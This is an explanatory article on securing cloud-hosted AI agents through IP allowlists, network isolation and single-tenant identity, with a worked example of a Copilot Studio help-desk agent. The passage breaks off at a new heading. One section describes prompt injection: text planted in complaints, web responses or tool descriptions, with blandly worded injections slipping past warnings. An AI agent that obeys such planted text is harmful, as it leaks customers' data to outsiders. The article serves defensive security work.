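# Network isolation, IP-range restriction and single-tenant registration for cloud-hosted AI agent platforms

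## The traffic and identities of a cloud-hosted agent

Network isolation, IP-range restriction and single-tenant registration are controls for AI agents that run in a cloud provider's data centre rather than on a company's own machines. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can look things up and act in other systems as well as reply in text. IP-range restriction limits the network addresses from which people and programs can reach the agent. Network isolation puts the agent's traffic on private routes and limits the outside destinations it can contact. Single-tenant registration confines the agent's own identity to one organisation's directory of users and software, so it can't be used in another organisation's directory. Companies used these controls for ordinary business software long before they had agents. Agents place greater demands on these controls than most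 software does, because they read text written by strangers while connected to databases and mailboxes.

The examples from here on use an invented company, Alder Supplies, whose office reaches the internet from the addresses 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. An employee has built a help-desk agent in Microsoft Copilot Studio, a service for making agents with little or no code. The agent runs on Microsoft's servers. It answers questions from Alder's staff, sends email and reads the company's customer database, which runs on a server in Alder's own network.

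### What Alder has on the platform

Copilot Studio is part of Power Platform, Microsoft's family of tools for building business software. Many organisations use the platform, and Alder's tenant is its separate space there, with its own users and data. The tenant's accounts are in Microsoft Entra ID, which checks passwords and issues credentials. Alder can keep several environments in the tenant, such as one for testing and one for agents in daily use. Each environment holds agents, apps and data under one set of policies. According to *Machine Identity Governance*, documentation from the identity-security vendor SailPoint, an agent's environment determines where the platform stores the agent and which database goes with it in Dataverse, Power Platform's built-in data store.

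Staff talk to the agent through a channel, in this case Microsoft Teams. Microsoft's *Define your solution architecture* lists other channels, including web chat, WhatsApp, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The agent reads from or acts on other systems through packaged links called connectors. Microsoft offers about 1,400 ready-made connectors, and Alder's agent uses two, one for the database and one for email.

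When a person or program signs in, Entra ID issues an access token, a signed, time-limited credential that identifies the caller, the intended service and the issuer. An agent therefore needs its own identity. An app registration is the Entra ID record that gives software an identity, and a service principal represents that software inside one tenant, where administrators grant it permissions. Microsoft's *Quotas, limits, app registration, certificates, and configuration values for Copilot Studio* explains that Copilot Studio creates both automatically and controls the credentials. According to Microsoft, this changed on 18 March 2026, when all new agents began to receive an Entra Agent ID. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* defines this as a service principal with the subtype "Agent". Older agents keep their app registrations for now,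 and both kinds of agent use the same underlying sign-in procedure.

### One question, hop by hop

An employee uses Teams to ask an agent to check whether the replacement router for customer 4471 has shipped and, if it has, to email the customer the tracking number.

Her message goes from her laptop, across Alder's office network and the public internet, to Microsoft's Teams servers, which receive it from an IP address in Alder's range. She signed in to Teams with her work account, so this hop uses her own identity, which Alder's tenant verifies. Microsoft's *Overview of multitenant mode in Copilot Studio (preview)* calls this step user-to-client authentication and places it outside the agent.

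Teams then forwards the message to the agent. Microsoft describes this hop for Azure Bot Service, its message-passing layer for chatbots, with which Copilot Studio agents also communicate. A person's device never connects directly to the bot's endpoint. The channel, in this case Teams, manages the session, converts the message into a common format and passes it on. Microsoft runs the machines on both sides of the hop when the channel is Teams, whereas Slack runs in its own data centres. In both cases, the agent receives the connection from the channel's servers and not from her laptop's address, which matters to anyone who wants to filter traffic by address.

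The channel and the agent identify themselves to each other with access tokens from Entra ID. These tokens identify the software. A setting determines whether the agent also receives the identity of the person asking. Under "Authenticate with Microsoft", Teams passes the employee's Entra identity to the agent. Under "No Authentication", the agent gets no user token and anyone can ask it questions, which suits a public website that answers common questions. Teams does not allow "No Authentication".

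Next the agent sends the question to a language model, together with its instructions and descriptions of its tools. Pluto Security, a firm that tested the platform, found that a single conversational turn could use three models. The defaults at the time were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for planning, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for prompts inside a topic and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for operating a browser. Alder picks each model from a menu. The platform calls the model under its own arrangement with the supplier, without using the employee's login, and the model runs on either the platform's or the supplier's machines. The model returns text proposing to run the database tool for customer 4471. It has no connection to the database, so the agent's runtime, the Microsoft software that executes the agent, makes the call.

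That call goes through the database connector, still on Microsoft's machines, and from there to Alder's server. The connector has to log in as somebody, and this is the hop where a company can most easily get identity wrong. If the tool uses the employee's sign-in, the query returns only what her own account may read. If it uses maker credentials, the login of the person who built the agent, it returns whatever the builder may read, whoever is asking. Microsoft warns that maker credentials can lead to oversharing, but allows both options by default. If a company forbids maker credentials, an agent that runs on a schedule fails because nobody is present to sign in. The choice also depends on the channel, since Microsoft supports user sign-in for tools in Teams, SharePoint and custom websites, for instance, but not in mobile apps or on the demonstration website that comes with each agent.

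If Alder kept its customer records in Dataverse instead, the platform would translate the question into a database query and apply Dataverse's table, row and column permissions to it, according to Microsoft. An agent that needs to access Dataverse data under its own identity can have an agent user, an account to which administrators assign security roles. Microsoft offers this feature as a preview.

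The agent emails the customer through the second connector, and it again matters whose login the connector uses. With maker credentials, the email comes from the builder's account, even if the builder has never heard of customer 4471.

The answer returns along the same hops. The model receives the database record along with the question and produces a reply, which the agent sends to Teams with a token obtained under its own identity. Teams then delivers the reply to the laptop. Dataverse also keeps a copy of the conversation. In Pluto's tests, transcripts appeared there about thirty minutes after each conversation ended, and they included the model's written reasoning about which tool to use.

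### Where a rule can act

An administrator can set a rule on the source address of an inbound request, on the destination of an outbound request, or on the identity attached to either.

Inbound traffic means requests that reach the agent or its data. An IP firewall accepts or refuses each request based on its source address. Microsoft scheduled Copilot Studio's IP firewall for general availability in December 2025. Administrators usually write the permitted addresses as ranges in CIDR notation, which Microsoft also uses to publish the address ranges of its Microsoft 365 services.

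An IPv4 address has 32 binary digits, written as four numbers from 0 to 255 that each stand for eight digits. The number after the slash is how many digits, counted from the left, all addresses in the range share. In 203.0.113.0/24, the first 24 digits are fixed and the other 8 can vary, so the range holds 2⁸ = 256 addresses, from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. A computer at 203.0.113.77 is inside Alder's range, but one at 203.0.114.77 is outside it. A range ending in /n holds 2³²⁻ⁿ addresses, so 203.0.113.77/32 is a single address. An administrator who types /16 by mistake for /24 admits 65,536 addresses instead of 256.

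Outbound traffic consists of the requests an agent sends to other systems, such as a database, a mail server or a website. A rule on this traffic checks each destination against an allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations, and the system refuses requests to any other. Microsoft provides network controls on Copilot Studio agents' outbound traffic through Entra. Other platforms have their own controls; GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced an allowlist that administrators can apply to its coding agent across all of an organisation's repositories.

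An identity rule uses the token to check who the caller is and which tenant issued the credential. It can apply to the employee's request to the agent and to the agent's request to the database. A single rule can also check both identity and address. For example, Conditional Access, Entra's policy system, can require a particular network location before Entra issues the agent a token for a connector. Microsoft says that such policies on the agent's identity currently take effect only when the agent runs in Teams. On other channels, administrators can view the agent's connector permissions, but Entra does not apply the policy.

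### Outside the company's firewall

Much of this would be simpler if Alder ran the agent on a server in its own building, because staff, agent and database would all be behind the company's firewall and traffic between them would never cross it. With the agent in Microsoft's cloud, a question about a router leaves the building, and the database query comes back in from the internet through an opening that Alder has to make deliberately in the firewall.

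The query arrives from an address that Alder shares with other customers. Microsoft's *Connectors outbound IP addresses* lists the addresses from which ready-made connectors call other systems. It groups them by "multi-tenant region", with no separate entry for any customer. The European entry has 216 distinct addresses, fewer than Alder has in its one office range, and they serve every customer's connectors in that region. Pluto's tests are consistent with the list. When the firm's test agent contacted an external tool server, the request came from 20.86.93.37, which belongs to a published European block of 32 addresses (a /27). The request also carried the agent's name and identifiers as data fields, but the address alone would not have distinguished the agent from another customer's.

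Alder must allow these shared addresses so that its own agent can reach the database. Microsoft tells customers to allow the AzureConnectors service tag, a name it maintains for the whole set, so that they do not have to list each address. This rule blocks most of the internet but still admits connectors that belong to other customers in the same region, so the database also needs its own login check.

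Customers share servers as well as addresses. According to Microsoft's general description of Power Platform, a back-end cluster, which is a group of servers working as one, holds all the data of the tenants assigned to it. The web front end reads the user's organisation from the access token and directs the browser to the cluster that holds that organisation's tenant. Only two of the cluster's small internal services accept connections from the public internet. Alder's separation from the other tenants on its cluster therefore depends on software that matches each request to the right tenant, whereas a company with its own server room could also rely on separate machines.

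### Four threats

A stolen access token is the most obvious risk. Someone who copies the employee's token from an infected laptop can use it from anywhere until it expires, unless the receiving service also checks where the request comes from. The agent's own identity is less useful to a thief, at least as Microsoft describes the design. Nobody in Alder's tenant, including administrators, can generate tokens for an Entra Agent ID. The agent also reaches every system it uses through the connector platform, so a thief could not use the agent's connector permissions directly on Outlook. Certain administrators can create new secrets for an older app registration, but Copilot Studio gives that registration no permissions, and the resulting tokens give no access to customer data.

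An employee who plans to take the customer list to a competitor doesn't need to steal credentials, because she already has a valid account and works from a permitted IP address. If the database tool runs on maker credentials, she may not even need permission to read the database, because the agent uses the builder's permissions. She passes both the address and sign-in checks, which leaves only how much data she requests and where it goes to check.

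A user from another organisation on the platform can hold a genuine Entra token issued by the wrong tenant, and another organisation's application can call from the same connector addresses as Alder's agent. Copilot Studio's ordinary single-tenant mode blocks such a user in Teams with the message "You don't have access to talk to this bot. Contact the owner." That check doesn't apply to an application that connects directly to Alder's database.

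Prompt injection is text in a message or document that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. An attacker needs no access to Alder's systems to use it. A customer can write such text into a complaint, which Alder's staff file in the database, and the agent later reads it in the same model input as an employee's question. Pluto tested three other routes by which outside text reaches a Copilot Studio agent: web responses, tool descriptions and the instructions of connected agents, which other agents can call as tools. Openly worded commands tended to trigger a visible warning, but blander text with the same purpose got through on every route. If Alder's agent follows such an instruction and emails a customer's record to a stranger, the request comes from Alder's real agent, under a login Alder approved and through a connector Alder installed for sending email.

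## Restricting which addresses can reach an agent

A stolen access token is much less useful if it works only from the office it came from. Power Platform's IP firewall applies this kind of restriction to a whole environment. The firewall originally covered only Dataverse, and Microsoft's *IP firewall in Power Platform environments* still describes it that way. Microsoft later extended it to Copilot Studio, where it covers the web app employees use to build agents and some of the routes people use to talk to them.

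The firewall can protect Alder Supplies' conversation transcripts in Dataverse, but the customer database is on Alder's own server and needs Alder's own firewall.

Sources conflict on whether the Copilot Studio extension is still in preview. Microsoft announced a private preview in March 2025 and opened a public preview on 14 July. Its release plan lists general availability on 12 December 2025, and Microsoft says it gives full dates only for features it has released. However, a mirrored copy of the extension's documentation includes a notice that preview features "aren't meant for production use". The copy is undated and may be older than the release, so the release plan is better evidence. Microsoft may also have closed some of the known gaps listed in the copy.

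The firewall works only in Managed Environments, which have extra administrative controls and come with Microsoft's premium licences. Their users also need one of several higher-priced Microsoft 365 subscriptions, such as E5.

### What happens to a request

Suppose an employee at her desk opens a table in Dataverse, and her laptop sends the request from 203.0.113.20 with her access token. According to Microsoft, the firewall evaluates requests after authentication, so a permitted address does not replace a login.

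The firewall compares the source address with the configured ranges. Alder has entered 203.0.113.0/24, which includes 203.0.113.20, so the request goes through and the employee sees whatever her security role allows. If she tries again from a coffee shop whose address is 198.51.100.7, the address is outside the range. Administrators can exempt certain Microsoft services and programs, but if no exemption applies, Dataverse refuses the request and shows a message that access from her IP address is blocked. In audit-only mode, which is meant for trials, the firewall records the address but lets the request through.

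Copilot Studio follows the same steps but shows different messages. An employee who tries to open Copilot Studio from the coffee shop to edit the agent gets an error with the administrator's email address. Someone who tries to chat with the agent on its demonstration website sees a message saying that the agent isn't available from their IP address and that they should contact the agent's owner.

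The source address is harder to establish if the company uses a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests on behalf of another system and passes them on. The proxy opens its own connection to Dataverse, so the request arrives from the proxy's address instead of the laptop's. If Alder added the proxy to the allowlist, anyone who could reach the proxy would pass the address check, including the employee in the coffee shop. Microsoft provides a separate field for reverse proxy addresses. The proxy must also write each user's original address into the forwarded header, a line of text sent with the request. If the firewall still doesn't work after an administrator has entered the proxy correctly, Microsoft advises checking that the proxy sends this header. Any sender can write a header, so the address check is only as reliable as the proxy.

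### Settings and defaults

The firewall is off until an administrator turns it on, either for one environment or for a group of them. Its settings then have these defaults:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed IP ranges | Empty | Admits up to 200 IPv4 or IPv6 ranges |
| Audit-only mode | On | Records addresses and refuses nobody |
| Microsoft trusted services | On | Exempts Microsoft services such as monitoring and support |
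| All application users | On | Exempts programs that sign in under their own identity |
| Individual application users | Off | Exempts only the programs an administrator names |
| Service tags | None selected | Admits all addresses of the chosen Microsoft services |
| Reverse proxy addresses | Empty | Identifies proxies that forward users' original addresses |

Turning the firewall on and entering Alder's range doesn't block anyone yet, because audit-only mode is on. The employee in the coffee shop can still get in, and so can a thief with her token. Microsoft's *Control Access to Dataverse with IP Firewall* recommends using this mode for at least a week and reviewing the logs carefully before enforcement. During that week, Alder might discover that its warehouse uses a different internet provider, whose addresses nobody had listed.

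Microsoft doesn't support the firewall's audit logs in tenants that use bring-your-own-key, an older arrangement in which customers supply their own encryption keys. In those tenants, audit-only mode neither blocks requests nor records them in these logs. Microsoft advises these customers to migrate to its newer system for customer-managed keys.

Administrators who configure the firewall through Dataverse's API can also end up with one that blocks nothing if they copy Microsoft's sample request and change only the address ranges. The sample keeps both general exemptions, allows 13 service tags and turns on audit-only mode, which records visitors without blocking them.

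These permissive defaults let an administrator find a wrong IP range in a log before it locks anyone out. In an enforced firewall, the same error can shut a company out of its own data, and a change to the list typically takes five to ten minutes to take effect. The danger is that someone sees the switch set to "On" and assumes the firewall is already enforcing the list.

Turning off audit-only mode leaves the two general exemptions in place. The exemption for application users is the more serious. Alder might have a stock-control program that signs in under its own identity each night and copies delivery dates into Dataverse. By default, the firewall accepts requests made with that program's credentials from any address, even if someone has stolen them. Microsoft presents the firewall as a defence against stolen tokens for both people and unattended programs, but it protects unattended programs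 only after an administrator turns off this exemption.

Clearing the general exemption blocks only third-party programs, and Microsoft's own applications keep their access. For a time, administrators had to treat all third-party programs alike. *Power Platform*, a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT company itelio, announced a finer control that lets them exempt individual programs. An administrator clears the general exemption and then marks each program that should keep its access. According to the notice, the admin centre has no control for this, so the marking can be done only through the programming interface.

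As Microsoft describes it, the mark lets a program bypass the address restrictions altogether, so a thief with the stock-control program's credentials could still connect from anywhere. Stolen credentials for a program without the mark would work only from allowed addresses. Alder gains most if it exempts few programs and gives each narrow permissions.

Microsoft warns that turning off both general exemptions may stop other services from working, including automated workflows in Power Automate. If these workflows fail, administrators should add the service tags for Microsoft's connectors. Other services need different tags. For example, a Dataverse plug-in that calls Copilot Studio needs the PowerPlatformPlex tag. Administrators who enter tags through the API must copy the names exactly from the settings page, or the restrictions may not work correctly.

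Each tag also admits other customers' traffic, as in Alder's own firewall. ChatGPT's published addresses have the same limit. According to OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, they identify a network that OpenAI operates, not a specific user or workspace.

### One token from two addresses

Suppose the employee signs in at her desk at 9:00, and Entra ID issues her a token that lasts until 10:00. At 9:20 someone copies the token from her infected laptop and presents it to Dataverse from 198.51.100.7. The token is unexpired, correctly signed, and issued for the right tenant and service. If Dataverse checked only the token, the thief could see everything the employee can see.

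When the firewall enforces Alder's list, the employee's request from 203.0.113.20 succeeds and the thief's request fails, although both carry the same token. The firewall checks the address of every request, so a successful request from the office doesn't allow later ones from elsewhere. In audit-only mode, the thief would get in, and the log would show the unfamiliar address afterwards. Even with the list enforced, he would get in if he could route his request through a computer in Alder's office, because it would then arrive from a permitted address.

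Conditional Access can also restrict location, but it checks the address when Entra issues a token. Entra issued this token when the employee signed in from the office at 9:00, and the thief can use it without signing in. The policy doesn't stop him until 10:00, when he has to request a new token from an address that isn't permitted, so he has forty minutes to download data.

Continuous access evaluation, an Entra feature, shortens that period by letting the service that receives a token apply location rules itself, without waiting for the token to expire. Each service's developers must build in support for it, so Alder can't assume that every system its staff use would refuse the token at 9:20.

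Some products check addresses only when people log in. MuleSoft's *Managing IP Allowlists in Access Management* describes such a rule for Anypoint Platform, the company's service for connecting business systems. The rule blocks and logs sign-in attempts from outside the permitted ranges. This makes a stolen password less useful but does little about a session already opened from a permitted address.

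Sign-in rules are more precise. Venn, a workplace-security company, advises customers who use Claude to set address restrictions in their identity provider where they can, because a provider such as Entra can apply them to particular users or types of device. Alder could then restrict its accounts team to the office and exempt an engineer who travels. The Power Platform firewall has one list for everyone in an environment, so the engineer would need to connect through the office, for example by VPN, or use a separate environment. A company can use both kinds of check, so that the identity provider decides who may log in from where and the firewall blocks a token used from an address that isn't on its list.

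### Channels outside the check

The Copilot Studio extension checks web chat and the programming interfaces that carry conversations. According to Microsoft, it doesn't check agents that people use through Teams, Microsoft 365 Copilot or outside channels such as Facebook, or agents connected to Dynamics 365 Customer Service, Microsoft's product for support desks. Alder's staff talk to their agent in Teams, so the firewall can't stop an employee in a coffee shop from asking it for a customer's record, even though it can stop her from editing the agent there.

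The gap exists partly because the agent receives its connection from the Teams servers, not from the laptop. *Foundry Agents and Custom Engine Agents through the Corporate Firewall* (graemefoster, 2026) describes the same arrangement for companies that host agents on private networks, where the agent is inside the network and Teams and Copilot are outside it. To apply Alder's list to a Teams message, the platform would need the employee's original address from Teams, much as it needs the forwarded header from a reverse proxy.

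An administrator could easily miss this gap. To test the restriction on agent users, Microsoft suggests opening the agent's demonstration website from an address that isn't on the list. The firewall covers that site, so the test succeeds even if every employee uses Teams, which the firewall doesn't cover. Microsoft's main page on the firewall, which explains how to turn it on, doesn't mention the uncovered channels.

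Microsoft lists these channels as known limitations and says the restrictions will expand to more endpoints over time. Zenity's *How Copilot Studio Agents Can Slip Past Power Platform’s Firewall* called the Microsoft 365 Copilot gap a critical security vulnerability, partly because the administrator who approves an agent there may not know about the firewall. Microsoft's description is fair for a company that has read the list and chosen its channels accordingly, but a company that bought the feature to restrict an agent to its office network has the problem Zenity describes.

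The extension also applies new restrictions to a chat only after its session restarts. If Alder discovers the stolen token at 9:30 and tightens its list, the thief can continue a web chat he has already begun. Alder would have to end his access some other way, such as by disabling the employee's account, and even that may not take effect immediately if the service accepts a token until it expires.

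Administrators can block the channels that the firewall doesn't cover. Power Platform's data policies treat each publishing channel as a connector that an administrator can block, and Microsoft says that makers can then publish agents only to the remaining channels. A newer rule, "Agent access channels", is in preview and does this for a whole group of environments. Like other group rules, it takes effect only after an administrator has published it, not just saved it.

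Rajeev Pentyala, who blogs about Power Platform, tried the newer rule on a sample agent. He cleared the boxes for Facebook and WhatsApp, and both channels were then greyed out in Copilot Studio. He reports that the rule also cuts off agents already published to a blocked channel, and that makers can't get around it with code. Both points matter to a company that adopts the firewall late, when employees may have been publishing agents for months.

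The rule is rather coarse, however. Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot share one box, so Alder can't use the rule to block Copilot but keep Teams. Pentyala's list had no separate boxes for Slack or Telegram, and both stayed available after he applied the rule. He had left the "Direct Line channels" box ticked. It is named after Microsoft's general interface for connecting websites and apps to agents. Clearing that box might have removed Slack and Telegram, but might also have removed the web chat that the firewall does protect.

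Alder could move its agent from Teams to web chat, which would put every question through the address check, but staff could no longer use the agent in the program they already have open. If it keeps Teams, it can use Conditional Access to restrict where people sign in. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Conditional Access policy issues* lists a blank chat window and an agent that stops responding in Teams among the symptoms of a policy that interferes with an agent. Alder would need to test its location rule with the agent itself, because an employee who sees a blank window can't tell that her address is the cause.

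### Allowlists on other platforms

OpenAI has separate address restrictions for companies that build software on its models and for companies whose staff use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* covers requests to the API, the interface that programs use. If Alder wrote its own agent and ran it on a server at 203.0.113.50, OpenAI could refuse requests from any other address, even requests with Alder's valid API key. The list holds up to 50 addresses or ranges. It doesn't restrict user sign-in or the website where developers manage their accounts, so companies need a different defence against stolen developer passwords.

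A company can set the API allowlist for its whole organisation or for one project, and a project's own list replaces the organisation's. If Alder permits only 203.0.113.0/24 across the organisation, but a project has an active list containing only 198.51.100.0/24, OpenAI will refuse that project's requests from the first range and accept those from the second. The API allowlist is incompatible with Private Link, OpenAI's option for connections from a private Azure network.

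OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes the control for staff, which is available to Enterprise and Edu customers and is off by default. It is almost the opposite of MuleSoft's rule. People can sign in and switch between workspaces from any address, but ChatGPT loads new data only if the request comes from a permitted address. OpenAI says the restriction applies across all major ChatGPT features, including file downloads, and does not affect its own internal systems. A separate list covers the Compliance API, which a company's monitoring tools use to connect to the workspace. Enforcement for Compliance API keys is always on.

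Jamie, a cloud-based AI assistant that records meetings and answers questions about them, lets Enterprise customers restrict its web, desktop and mobile apps with one list of IP addresses, which applies to every sign-in method. Jamie also checks the address when someone records a meeting or asks the assistant a question, so the restriction still applies if a person signs in at the office and then opens their laptop elsewhere while still signed in.

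Anthropic offers its IP allowlist only on Claude's Enterprise plan. According to Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* (2026), the company checks the source address of every authenticated request, so a valid login from an unlisted address isn't enough. Customers can't edit the list themselves and must send their ranges to Anthropic's staff, who add them to the account. Anthropic warns that leaving out a range could lock users out. Venn says that the restriction covers a customer's entire Claude organisation on all device types and can't be limited to some users. Anthropic doesn't name the apps and interfaces the list covers, so a company that has also built agents on Claude's API would need to ask whether it applies to their requests and, if it does, include the servers' addresses.

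## What a source address does and does not prove

When a request reaches Dataverse from 203.0.113.20, Alder can conclude that the sender could send and receive traffic through that address at that moment. A sender can't easily fake the address, because the two machines exchange several messages before any data moves, and the replies go to the address given. But the address doesn't identify a person or a device, and for much internet traffic it doesn't even narrow the sender down to one household or company.

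### One address, many people

The usual reason is address translation. Alder's laptops have private addresses that work only inside the office, and the office router replaces them with a public address when a request leaves. The router records which laptop sent each request so that it can return the replies, but Dataverse receives only the public address. Forty employees might share 203.0.113.20, along with a visitor on the office wifi if Alder sends guest traffic out the same way. The firewall can't distinguish between them, so an investigator who wants to know which of them opened a table has to look at the login.

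An office VPN sends a remote employee's traffic through the office first, so a request from her kitchen arrives from Alder's range. The VPN is meant to do this, but anyone who takes over her VPN login gets an office address too. Malware on a laptop at her office desk doesn't need the VPN, because it can send requests from that laptop using the token stored there.

Internet providers translate addresses on a much larger scale, sometimes putting thousands of subscribers behind one. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) measured this using hourly request counts for each address from the logs of a large content delivery network. One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households follows a smooth daily cycle. They labelled an address "massively shared" if its strongest rhythm over three weekdays was 24 hours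 long and a curve built from its three strongest rhythms fitted the hourly counts well (an R² above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect fit). When they pooled traffic from addresses known to serve one subscriber each, they needed between 45 and 160 addresses to pass this test. An address that passes therefore probably has at least 50 to 100 subscribers behind it.

Hsu and colleagues' test flagged only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses as shared, but those addresses sent 41.1% of all IPv4 requests. That share was 36% in January 2024 and 45% in October 2025, and it ranged from 29% in Europe as a whole to 97% in Guatemala. They couldn't see who was using each address, and they set the test to risk missing shared addresses rather than flagging unshared ones, so the true share may well be higher.

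If Alder adds a travelling engineer's mobile address to its allowlist, it may also admit a few hundred strangers who use the same phone network. They would still need a valid token, but the address check would no longer help keep them out. Business security services can have the same effect. Hsu and colleagues found that, in most countries where one corporate proxy service was heavily used, over 99% of its traffic came from massively shared addresses. If Alder sent its staff's traffic through such a service without a dedicated address, its allowlist would also admit the service's other customers. An AI search engine's addresses also met the study's test for shared addresses, although no user connects from them. The search engine fetches pages when people ask it questions, so its traffic rises and falls with their daily activity.

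### Other customers inside a provider's range

Alder's database accepts connections from Microsoft's shared connector addresses, which other customers' connectors also use. Some cloud services make this weakness worse by letting a customer decide where a request goes and partly what is in it. *Microsoft Azure Firewall Bypass Vulnerability* (2024), an advisory from the security company Tenable, listed 11 such services in Azure, including Logic Apps, DevOps, Machine Learning and API Management. A customer in one tenant could have the service send a request to a server in another tenant, and the request got through if the second tenant's firewall allowed the service's tag. A login check on the server would have stopped the request that the address rule let in.

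Microsoft's *Improved Guidance for Azure Network Service Tags* (2024) gives the example of Azure Monitor's availability tests, which regularly contact a customer's website to check that it is up. Every customer's tests come from the same public addresses. According to Microsoft, the damage an attacker who was another customer could do depended on whether the receiving server checked logins, how much of the request they could write and whether they could read the response.

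Microsoft confirmed Tenable's report on 31 January 2024, a week after receiving it, and paid a bounty. After investigating further, it told Tenable that service tags worked as designed and that this was not a firewall bypass. Microsoft rewrote its documentation in May, and both companies published on 3 June. Tenable kept the word "bypass" in its title and a severity rating of High, and noted that the behaviour remained. Microsoft said it had found no sign that anyone had used the behaviour in an attack.

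The dispute over the name makes little difference to a customer. Microsoft says a service tag is not a security boundary, and both companies advise adding authentication behind service tags. For availability tests, the customer can put a secret token in a header of each test request and reject requests without it.

The finding is more than two years old, but it still matters for how people connect agents. Microsoft's *IP address configuration for Power Automate* says that workflows with a general-purpose HTTP step, which can call any web address, need the LogicApps and PowerPlatformPlex tags. If Alder's agent starts such a workflow to reach a server in the office, Alder has to open its firewall to a service on Tenable's list.

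### Addresses that change hands

A narrow allowlist entry can also admit the wrong machine, because cloud providers reuse addresses. Suppose Alder rents a cloud server for its stock-control program and a supplier adds the server's address to its allowlist. When Alder gives up the server, the address goes back into the provider's pool, and another customer can receive it. The supplier's allowlist still accepts that address until somebody deletes the entry.

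*Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (Pauley et al., 2022) examines what traffic a cloud customer might receive at an IP address that previously belonged to another customer. Over 101 days from March 2021, the researchers rented more than 3 million servers in one Amazon region, which gave them 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of those available there. They received over 5 million messages from other cloud services, many containing sensitive data such as financial transactions, locations and personal details. They also found 5,446 internet domains that were exploitable because they still pointed to addresses their owners had given up, including 23 of the 1,000 most popular domains.

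These numbers describe data sent to an old address. With an allowlist, the risk is that a service still grants access to whoever now holds an old address, and there is much less evidence for that. Pauley, Domico and colleagues (2025), in *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale*, write that nobody has yet observed such an attack and that it would be exceedingly difficult. The attacker must draw the right address by chance and then work out which services still admit it. In the 2022 figures, even 3 million rentals gave the researchers only slightly better than an even chance of holding any particular address. The odds improve if the target service is known to admit many customers by address, because the attacker then needs only one of their discarded addresses.

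According to the 2025 paper, large providers hand out free addresses more or less at random, and Amazon waits only 30 minutes before reusing one. The paper proposes that providers give customers with short rentals the addresses that others also held only briefly, since those are less likely to appear in anyone's old settings. Attackers searching the pool would tend to get these addresses, because holding millions of addresses is expensive and they have to return them quickly. In simulations, the rule reduced attackers' success by 83.8% compared with providers' current methods, even when the attacker had many accounts.

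Alder can't change how Amazon or Microsoft allocates addresses. But *Cloud Squatting*, Pauley and McDaniel's question-and-answer page on the 2022 study, recommends reserving addresses, which the customer then keeps until it releases them. Alder could wait to release an address until the supplier has removed the entry for it.

### What two large thefts show

In 2024 thieves used real usernames and passwords to break into customer accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data in the cloud. The Hacker News' *Snowflake Breach Exposes 165 Customers' Data in Ongoing Extortion Campaign* (2024) reported that up to 165 customers' data was potentially exposed. Computer Weekly quoted Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated, as saying the thieves had accessed over 100 customer tenants. Malware had collected most of these credentials, some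 as early as 2020, and SecurityWeek reports that around 80% of the accounts had a known earlier exposure.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* lists three factors that Mandiant found the affected accounts had in common. The accounts did not require a second login step such as a code from a phone, still used the stolen passwords, and had no network allowlist.

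An enforced allowlist would have refused a stolen password used from an unlisted address. But we can't tell from these cases alone how much difference allowlists make, because they include only victims. If nine in ten Snowflake customers had no allowlist, then nine in ten victims would lack one even if allowlists were useless. The three weaknesses also occurred together, and a fresh password or a second login step might have prevented the thefts. To separate their effects, we would need to know how many customers with each protection the thieves tried and failed to rob.

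The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens in August 2025 comes closer to providing that. Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, and many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then into Drift's Amazon environment, where they took OAuth refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without anyone signing in again. From 8 to 18 August the attackers used the stolen tokens to query customers' data. CyberScoop puts the number of targeted customers at more than 700.

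Okta, which sells identity systems, says in *The Salesloft incident* that its logs showed attempts to use a stolen Drift token to access its Salesforce data, and that they failed because they came from an unauthorised address. It calls the address restriction the most important control in preventing the breach. Workday, however, confirmed that the incident had affected it, and Cyber Daily reports that the attackers had limited access to the Salesforce data of Tanium, another security company.

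Okta's account is better evidence than a list of what victims lacked, since it describes particular requests and why they failed. But it is still a company's report on its own defences, in a post that also promotes an identity-security standard. By November, Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) was crediting a short list of controls, required of its critical suppliers since late 2023, for its escape from both this theft and a later one at Gainsight, another software supplier. CyberScoop compared Okta with Zscaler, a security company whose data the same attackers did reach, but the two companies differ in many ways and the comparison can't show which difference mattered. It would be far more informative to know how many of the 700 organisations restricted addresses, and how many of those lost data anyway.

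The attackers may also have made Okta's job easier by not connecting from Drift's own Amazon environment, which they had already entered. An address rule for Drift's token has to admit the servers Drift normally connects from, so queries sent from that environment might have come from permitted addresses. The rule stopped this attack, but the case doesn't show whether it would stop a more careful attacker.

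### The zero-trust objection

Security specialists who favour "zero trust" object to giving anyone access because of where they connect from. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by NIST, the American standards agency, as Special Publication 800-207, sets out the best-known version. It holds that network location alone does not imply trust, so a request from inside the company's own network must meet the same security requirements as one from outside. The company decides on access for each session after checking who is asking and the state of their device.

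This is a strong argument against a database that answers anyone behind the AzureConnectors tag, but not against address rules in general, because the same document lists the requester's network location among the facts an access policy may consider. Alder's Dataverse firewall uses network location this way, since its only effect is to refuse requests that the login would have allowed.

The Drift case is hard to reconcile with the stricter zero-trust argument that good identity checks make the source address redundant. The tokens were genuine, so a check of their validity alone would have passed them, and no employee was present to complete a second login step. The address was one of the few things that distinguished the requests from Drift's ordinary traffic. Address rules are therefore most useful for programs that run unattended from a few fixed places and least useful for people who move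 around. Zero-trust advocates could still fairly warn that companies tend to neglect identity checks once they have a firewall.

### Keeping the list correct

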